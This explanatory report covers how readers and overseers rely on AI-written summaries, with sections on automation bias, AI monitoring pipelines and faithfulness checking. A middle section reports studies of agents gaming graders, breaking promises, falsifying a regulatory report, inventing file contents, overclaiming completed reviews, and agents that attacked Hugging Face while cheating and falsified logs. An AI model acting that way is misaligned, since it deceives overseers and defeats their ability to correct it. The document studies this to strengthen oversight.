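This result is encouraging for readers who go on to read the sources. An official who reads a one-sided summary about the Karsk crossing may still change their mind after reading all five reports. But the participants didn't have to look for the reviews, and a few customer comments are easier to read than a file of intelligence reports.

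Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Agencies therefore cannot rely on asking officials whether an AI summary affected their judgment. They would have to compare what officials believed before and after reading it.

### AI advice on identifying aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested it on a military identification task with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly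 varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with some background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. They changed their answers after AI advice 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject.

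The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because changing an answer counted as reliance even when the advice was right and therefore sensible to follow. The top of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 respondents correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

People changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser had been extensively tested, but they followed the AI more when the adviser was still in testing.

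Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a reasonable substitute for military personnel on this task, but a later experiment casts doubt on that. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets from the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the plane. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0 percent. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

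The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. But the cadets were also much better at recognizing planes. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this difference in skill, but the two groups also differed in nationality and took part three years apart.

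In the adjusted analysis, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This makes it less likely that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them. However, the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the first study.

### Rejecting sound advice

Readers who dismiss an accurate AI summary also end up with worse beliefs. Researchers call the rejection of reliable automated advice "algorithm aversion." Kahn and colleagues cite the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In 2003, by contrast, errors by the automated Patriot missile system and crews' habit of deferring to it contributed to two accidents that killed three people,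 according to Horowitz and Kahn.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in their experiment. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people had five easy rounds each, about 45 percent of them with AI advice. That makes about 1,580 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and to count people who kept that answer as rejecting the advice.

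Distrust can be expensive even if it is rarer than these figures suggest. If an AI summary correctly puts the chance of a closure at Karsk at 75 percent, but the governor ignores it because a chatbot wrote it, the region gives up the average gain of $750,000 from ordering emergency fuel.

Better AI may make readers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool can still mislead readers less often. If a tool makes a serious error in 10 percent of its summaries and readers catch half of them, 5 percent of summaries mislead. If a better tool makes such errors in 2 percent and readers catch none, only 2 percent mislead. But readers would not doubt those errors, which matters if one leads to a decision as serious as boarding a foreign ship.

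### What British officials wanted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should present AI-based intelligence to senior decision-makers. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the study. Researchers from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute interviewed 30 analysts and other officials, individually or in groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI results about a threat to an election.

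The decision-makers wanted strong assurance that an AI system performed well and was secure. They were more willing to trust its findings when non-AI sources supported them. They also trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes.

That last preference would not have protected anyone in the two recent incidents, because the invented football match was an event and the false report about the Chinese ship identified a cargo. Checking a claim against another source is a better test, but only if that source is independent.

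Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- The government's head of intelligence assessment should issue guidance on standard wording for the limits of AI-based intelligence, and on when to tell readers that AI was involved.
- Analysts should keep the main text understandable to anyone and provide technical details on request.
- The academy that trains British analysts should find out what AI training they need.
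- Decision-makers and their staff should be offered training on the basics of AI and how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before important decisions that depend on AI.
- The government should create a formal accreditation program for AI systems used in intelligence analysis.

The study is valuable because its participants make such decisions, but it shows what they said would earn their trust, which may differ from what would make their judgments more accurate. The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual. Hughes and colleagues also warn against using AI too little, because analysts who avoid it could miss patterns in the growing volume of data.

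### Labels, warnings, links and training

In the aircraft experiments, telling readers that a text came from AI had little effect on how often they changed their answers. Cadets did so in 6.5 percent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 percent with a human one. For matched members of the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

*When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month experiment on customers of an Asian car-sales site, where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. The researchers gave some review summaries no source label and labeled others as the work of AI or of a human editor. As the title suggests, an AI label can have commercial costs. But sales figures alone cannot show whether a label helps readers, because a buyer put off by it may have avoided a bad car or missed a good one.

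Warnings can change behavior. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. A matched sample of the public hardly reacted to the description. The cadets' caution was reasonable, but it could not make them more accurate because the advice was equally reliable in both cases. A warning improves judgment only if it appears more often on bad summaries than on good ones, so a standard disclaimer on every briefing can't help readers decide which ones to doubt.

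More specific information may work better. Wang and colleagues cite one experiment in which a model's confidence score helped people judge when to trust the model, and another in which explanations and guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

Wang and colleagues also cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it. Because readers may ignore links to sources, an agency could print the two or three most important passages beside the summary, much as the researchers showed participants the reviews.

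The evidence that training helps is indirect. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that biased chatbots had slightly less influence on people who already knew more about AI. Neither that study nor the one at West Point randomly assigned people to training, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. An agency could easily find out whether training helps by training half its staff first and giving everyone the same test with some flawed summaries.

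### From volunteers to senior officials

Senior officials may be harder to mislead than these participants. An online volunteer paid $2.50 to judge four products has little reason to check a summary, while an official may lose their job over a bad decision. Officials also often know the subject, and they have staff who can question a summary or ask the agency for the original reports.

Other differences could make officials easier to mislead. They have less time for each document, they cover many subjects, and they cannot try out the product. Staff protect them only if the staff read something other than the summary. If an assistant uses AI to shorten an AI-written briefing, the official may receive a claim that two people have approved and neither has checked. In the West Midlands case, the chief constable's staff gave him a false account of where the West Ham match came from.

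The tasks differ too. Cadets in the easier rounds could see the plane and check the advice. An official reading about a distant border is more like a participant in the harder rounds, in which the researchers hid one of the plane's three identifying features. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their analysis of automation bias because participants could not check the answer. The researchers also could not measure how people respond when an AI leaves something out, although omissions were the most common error in the AI-written medical notes.

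The experiments are good evidence that a summary's tone and placement can change readers' judgments, but their percentages should not be applied to a cabinet or a military command. Even the cadets, who were about 23 on average, were years away from making the decisions that senior officers make with the help of a staff.

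## People who oversee AI systems by reading AI-written reports

In the experiments on readers, participants could usually look at the plane or read the reviews, but people who supervise AI agents often can't check the source material themselves. An agent is an AI system that does a task on its own, for example by searching files, running commands and editing programs. The log of its steps can be too long for anyone to read, so the overseer relies on a report by another model or by the agent itself.

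People who investigate AI systems sometimes have to rely on AI to analyze the evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 extremely long logs. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigators wrote that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

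Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the log analysis, found that the AI analysts' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Each AI analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the material. The team checked the most important claims by hand and asked the AI analysts to set out their evidence, but it learned of some central events only on its third visit to OpenAI, when it received a much fuller set of logs. A better summarizer could not have supplied the missing logs. A team without AI would have had to pick a small sample and might have missed the same events.

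### How Anthropic summarizes what users do with Claude

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described in February 2025 how Anthropic watches for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A single request can look harmless when the overall pattern is not. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website, or may be running a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers. The monitoring works in five steps:

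1. A model reduces each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of words and word fragments long, to a few hundred. It notes what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
2. The model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a usage summary. This describes the types of use and possible harms, and cites representative interactions.
3. It assigns a level of harm, which determines which usage summaries people review.
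4. A reviewer reads the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.
5. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The random sample is a good safeguard, because the model could have cited only the interactions that support its conclusion. But reviewers open the originals only after a summary raises suspicion, so this process gives them no reason to look if the summaries leave out the misuse. Anthropic runs separate filters on individual requests, which may catch some of these cases.

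Anthropic's staff compared a sample of interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96 percent accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. If a usage summary covers 300 interactions and 2 percent of the interaction summaries lack something important, about six will be incomplete. These omissions hardly matter for detecting a click farm, which would show up in most of the other summaries, but they could hide a user who did only one dangerous thing.

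Sumers and colleagues found the usage summaries "harder to measure" because they contain more inference, and called the whole method early research. They designed it to catch misuse by users, so its results do not show how well it would detect an agent that misreports its own work.

### Why training can reward persuasive reports

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training changes the first model so that its answers score higher. This rewards whatever people approve of, so a false report can score as high as a true one when they can't tell the two apart.

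Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it admits the failure, it scores 0.3 points. If it falsely claims success, it scores 1 point when the rater believes the claim and nothing when the rater catches it. If raters catch a quarter of false claims, a false claim scores 0.75 points on average, so training will make false claims more common. Deducting a point for each false claim caught lowers that average only to 0.5, and with this penalty, admitting failure scores higher once raters catch more than 35 percent of false claims. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive, because training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent.

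*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after reading the model's answer and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one imitating ratings of similar arguments and the other imitating the public's preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

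| Task and reward | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after training | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. In the worst case, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. When answering questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than training itself.

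The experiment does not show deliberate deception. Nobody instructed the models to mislead, and the researchers did not establish whether the models had any internal sign that an answer was wrong. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. Either these models had no such sign or the method could not find it. The models were also small and dated from 2023, and evaluators with more time might have made fewer mistakes.

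### Models that side with their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing models' purposes in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents such as memos and news articles. Some copies learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

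| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader more on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use.

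When honesty appeared to earn reward, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. An overseer who sees only honest reports during testing therefore can't tell whether the model would still be honest if the grader appeared to reward something else, or if nobody appeared to be grading.

This is better evidence of deliberate deception than the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In one log that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" and then carried it out. But the results do not show that the model was pursuing a hidden long-term goal, or that the publicly released version of o3 behaves this way. They come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

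### When an agent's account differs from its log

Agents misreport their work outside experiments on rewards. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that, when they could not download a file, made up its contents and reported success. The researchers had deliberately restricted the agents' tools, which might have provoked the behavior.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from 12 models on tasks they could complete. Each agent was asked to review a set of files, for instance to find security problems, and to describe the scope of its review. The researchers used logs to check which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent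 of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap.

| Model (100 runs each) | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
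| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

When omissions are counted along with false statements, Grok-4.6's reports were misleading in 62 runs and Claude Opus 5's in 36. Counting only false statements would make Grok seem the most honest of these models and Opus much less honest.

The false claims hid problems in the files. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects there, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 percent, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

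When the researchers required an agent to delegate parts of the review to other agents, it covered more files. But it still did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model. The main agent summarizes other agents' summaries, so it can pass on a false claim without having seen the work.

These rates come from five demanding tasks, so they may not hold for every use of agents. The researchers also did not test human reviewers, who sometimes skim a long file and say they have read it.

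### What developers report about their own models

Developers describe similar problems in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's faults. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. But the company considers Claude Mythos 5.1 less likely than its earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

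Progress on a developer's own test may not carry over to other tasks. According to the website Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, 4.6 percent of the model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, down from 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a full review in 39 of the 100 runs by Smyth and colleagues.

OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. To fix this, it trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change and found that 93.6 percent of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading.

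### Real work, overstated results

Agents also misreport their work to ordinary users. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports.

To see what kinds of claims go wrong, they examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69 percent the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. Most of the agents had therefore done real work and drawn too strong a conclusion from it, as in these cases:

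| The agent's report | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| "Done" | The changes passed 225 tests, but the agent sent them to the wrong copy of the project |
| "deployed and healthy" | The health check was for an older version, and the new one had not started |
| "All clean" | The agent had kept only a line showing that a check had run, and a later check found an error |

Each of these agents could point to a real test or check, which makes such reports convincing. Sorting out a disputed claim took, on average, another 4.3 messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded computer time. The 339 claims include only errors that users noticed, so subtler errors may be more common than in this sample. The developers had also chosen to share their sessions publicly, so they may not be typical.

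*AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case that would be harder to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program worked on both test cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. That version might still have worked, but the agent had no evidence that it did.

None of these studies measured how often human programmers make such claims. People in other fields do make them, as the chief constable did in the West Midlands case.

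### Using AI to criticize AI

A second model can help people find flaws in a report. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find as many flaws as possible in summaries of stories and articles. Those who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found about 50 percent more flaws. They did not accept everything the model suggested. The people who wrote one set of summaries judged 71 percent of the criticisms valid when they came from people with help, and 73 percent when they came from people without it.

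People had written the summaries in that set to be misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Readers found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent with it. This is a large improvement, but readers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed but not explain why. An overseer who reads only the criticisms would miss those cases. People had written the misleading summaries, so the experiment does not show how well a critic would handle reports from a model that had become persuasive through training. If developers rewarded the critic for criticisms that people find convincing, it could also learn to persuade people when it is wrong.

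Later work gives the critic the log as well as the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to list the claims in an agent's report and compare each with the log. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and it was right about 91 percent of the claims it flagged. When the same model was given the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent and was right about 79 percent of those it flagged. Telling the model what kinds of errors to look for probably accounts for much of the difference, although the two methods also differed in other ways. Unlike Saunders and colleagues, the researchers did not test whether the detector improves people's decisions.

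A critic of this kind also depends on an accurate log. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the logs it examined from the Hugging Face attack. An overseer should therefore use a log that a separate system records and the agent cannot change.

### An agent's status report under the intelligence standards

The main questions in ICD 203 apply well to an agent's report. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to repair a plugin for a program called OpenCode. The plugin froze when it started. The agent tested it with a simple stand-in for OpenCode, where it started in 19 milliseconds, and then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it, and it froze again.

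| Question from the standards | What the agent could honestly have answered |
|---|---|
| What did you observe? | The plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for OpenCode |
| What did you infer? | The plugin will also start in OpenCode |
| How likely is that, and how strong is the evidence? | No basis for a percentage; low confidence, because the test did not use OpenCode's real services |
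| What else could explain the result? | The stand-in may lack whatever makes the plugin freeze |
| What would change the judgment? | Starting the plugin in OpenCode |

The agent's report gave the inference and left out the doubt. An honest version need not be much longer:

> The plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for OpenCode. I have not tried it in OpenCode itself, where one of the real services could still make it freeze.

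The rules on sources are just as useful. If the agent that reported "deployed and healthy" had been required to name the version the health check ran against, readers would have seen the mismatch. Overseers can check sources more easily than officials reading about a distant border can, because most of an agent's evidence is in a log that overseers can open.

The standards also discourage reports that are too cautious. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by scoring three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one hedged too heavily. A grader that penalized only false claims would give the accurate and overcautious reports the same score.

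Asking an agent these questions does not guarantee honest answers. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to explain how they scoped their reviews, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Like the analyst's report on the Chinese ship, a status report can have all the right headings and a false claim under one of them. Ordinary software could fill in some of the answers from the log, such as which files the agent opened, which tests it ran and on which version. The agent would still have to write the inferences and the alternative explanations, and overseers could spend their time checking those.

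## Checking each statement against its sources

A briefing can go through the same kind of check as an agent's work report, with the source documents taking the place of the log. The check, often called a faithfulness audit, has four steps:

1. Split the summary into single claims, each of which can be right or wrong on its own.
2. For each claim, find the source passage that bears on it most directly.
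3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. The result is the faithfulness score.

Suppose a model summarizes the invented report about the tents at Karsk like this:

> Two truck drivers saw army tents near the Karsk crossing on Monday. Satellite images from Tuesday show about forty tents and several artillery pieces. An engineer battalion put up the tents and is likely preparing to close the crossing.

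| Claim | Source passage | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Two truck drivers saw army tents near the crossing | "Two truck drivers saw army tents" | Supported |
| They saw the tents on Monday | "on Monday" | Supported |
| Tuesday's satellite images show about forty tents | "about forty tents" | Supported |
| The images show several artillery pieces | "no artillery" | Contradicted |
| An engineer battalion put up the tents | None | Not addressed |
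| The unit is likely preparing to close the crossing | "could be preparing" | Open to dispute |

A strict checker rejects the last claim because "likely" is stronger than "could", and the summary scores three out of six, or 50 percent. A lenient checker accepts it, which raises the score to 67 percent. Anyone comparing two AI tools therefore has to apply the same rule to both.

The two unsupported claims in the middle lower the score equally but need different responses. An editor can correct the artillery claim from the source. The claim about the engineer battalion might be true, since it could have come from the model's training data or from a document the checker doesn't have. Someone should look for that document before deleting the claim.

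### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularized the method. The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators then split the texts into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40 percent of them mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict per sentence would often have been misleading. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT and 71.5 percent for Perplexity, which could search the web. Claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning.

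These systems are long out of date, but the scoring method is still in use. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that estimated the scores with an error rate below 2 percent. That figure applies to the overall score, in which a wrongly accepted claim and a wrongly rejected one cancel out, so verdicts on individual claims can be less reliable.

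The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the sources neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly fit these assumptions, but briefings often don't. People could dispute whether the source supports the word "likely" in the Karsk summary, and an error about artillery matters more than an error about the day. The sources on Iraq's aluminum tubes disagreed with each other. A checker who found the CIA's paper first would have marked the centrifuge claim as supported, while one who found the Energy Department's first would have marked it as contradicted. An agency could give important claims more weight and add a fourth judgment, "sources conflict".

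The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

### Mistakes in splitting

Splitting a text into claims can change what it means. In the Karsk report, one driver says an officer told him the unit was there for a flood exercise. If the splitting step turns this into "The unit was there for a flood exercise", the checker is judging a different claim. *DnDScore* (2024) tested a method that gives the checker the missing context along with each claim, and some verdicts changed.

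Another problem with writing the context into every claim is that the checker judges the same information several times. *MedScore* (2025) points out that repetition can push a score up or down. Suppose a summary has ten claims, eight of them supported. If the splitting step lists one of the supported claims five more times, the score rises from 80 to 87 percent although the summary is the same.

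Claims can also be too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model treated a statement with several parts as one claim and accepted it on evidence for only some of the parts. For example, "Two truck drivers and a customs officer saw the tents" might be accepted when the source mentions only the drivers.

There is no agreed way to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. *VERISCORE* (2024) proposes what it calls a working definition of a checkable claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking methods, describes the evidence on splitting text into claims as mixed, because splitting can make checking more accurate but also introduces errors. An auditor should therefore keep the list of claims so that others can see what the score counted.

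### Current benchmarks

FACTS Grounding is one of two public leaderboards that measure how faithfully models use documents. Google's researchers designed it, and Kaggle, a data science platform Google owns, tests the models and keeps part of the test secret (Google DeepMind, 2025). Each model receives a document of up to roughly 24,000 words and a request, such as to summarize it, and must answer using only that document. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

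*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reported a top score of 74.2 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1 percent. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors, with Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0 percent and GPT-5.1 at 50.0 percent. The results do not cover any of the leading models of late 2026.

These scores understate how often individual claims are supported, because one unsupported claim fails a whole answer. If a model wrote 40 claims per answer and each had an independent 99 percent chance of being supported, only 67 percent of its answers would pass. The benchmark also fails answers that avoid errors by being vague, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" in reply to a question about what the challenges were.

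The other leaderboard belongs to Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In the version it introduced in November 2025, models summarize more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara's own detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10 percent. Rates were higher for long and technical articles, and intelligence reports may be more like those than like short news stories. Vectara keeps the articles secret, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the detector's scores.

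Results depend heavily on the test. On a third leaderboard, which uses a checker called FaithJudge, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 6.3 percent, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The same model failed about 30 percent of the tasks in FACTS Grounding. The documents, requests and rules all differ, so neither figure predicts how often the model would make such errors in a briefing.

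FaithJudge, also from Vectara, shows the AI checker errors that people have already marked in other models' answers based on the same article. This brings the checker's verdicts closer to human ones, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). An agency could do something similar by keeping a file of the mistakes its staff have found in earlier AI briefings on a subject.

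### How often AI checkers are wrong

Both leaderboards use AI to judge the answers. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human raters, who had rated 252 of 320 answers as fully supported and the other 68 as not fully supported. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and they average the two models' verdicts. The published rates imply the following counts.

| Judge | Unsupported answers caught (of 68) | Supported answers wrongly failed (of 252) | Verdicts matching people's |
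|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the benchmark's earlier instructions | 10 | 3 | 81% |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Because most of the answers were good, a judge that passed every answer would match people's verdicts more often than either of the chosen judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a judge in the earlier version of the benchmark, had the best overall match in the table but failed to flag 58 of the 68 bad answers. Anyone buying a checker should therefore ask how often it passes bad answers and how often it rejects good ones.

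The judges' mistakes also distort benchmark scores. People rated 79 percent of these answers as supported, but the two judges' average would have been 70 percent. A tool's score can therefore be several points too low, or too high if the judges pass more unsupported answers than they fail supported ones. The judges may also favor models from their own family, since models tend to rate their own answers too highly. The four leading models on FACTS Grounding were all Gemini models or GPT-5. Using judges from two companies reduces this problem, but other companies' models may still be at a disadvantage.

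Checking one claim should be easier than checking a long answer in which any claim could be wrong. Suppose a briefing has 40 claims, two of them unsupported, and a checker catches 80 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of supported ones. On average, it would flag 1.6 unsupported claims and 3.8 supported ones.

| | Total | Flagged on average | Not flagged on average |
|---|---|---|---|
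| Supported claims | 38 | 3.8 | 34.2 |
| Unsupported claims | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| All claims | 40 | 5.4 | 34.6 |

Only 1.6 of the 5.4 flags, or 30 percent, mark unsupported claims. If the checker's misses are independent, it has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, chance of catching both unsupported claims. In the other 36 percent of such briefings, at least one gets through.

The checker is still useful. An editor who reviews the flagged claims has to look up five or six instead of 40, and the share of unsupported claims in the briefing falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. But if the agency let software delete every flagged claim, the briefing would lose nearly four supported claims along with 1.6 unsupported ones. The editor may also start to ignore the flags, since seven in ten are false alarms.

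When the writing model makes fewer unsupported claims, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If the briefing had only one unsupported claim, the same checker would raise 4.7 flags on average, and only 17 percent of them would be correct.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can fail because the document doesn't exist, because it doesn't contain the claim, or because it is a poor source for the claim. Software can often detect the first problem by opening the link. Someone has to read the passage to find the second, and consider who wrote it and why to find the third.

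The largest recent study of such failures is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. 271 journalists assessed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found a significant sourcing problem, such as giving no source at all, in 31 percent of the answers, and a significant problem of some kind in 45 percent.

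| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error | Significantly wrong quotation, among answers with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini | 72% | 14% | 20% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest answers with significant factual errors, not counting errors in quotations. Sourcing and accuracy are separate, so an agency has to check both. A correct claim with a useless citation does less harm than a false claim, but the reader can't tell from the citation whether the claim is correct.

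Many of Gemini's failures came from attributing statements to sources without evidence. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it credited several statements to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of the five sources it listed was from CBC. The broadcasters had begun each question with a request to use their own material where possible, which may have encouraged these attributions. An official who asks a briefing tool to rely on a particular agency's reports could also get unsupported attributions to that agency.

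Other citations pointed to real articles that the answers didn't use. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of thorough research. Under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The other six included an article on first-class train seats and another on a mumps outbreak. In the earlier test of biographies, Min and colleagues had also found that Perplexity's citations were a poor indication of whether its claims were right.

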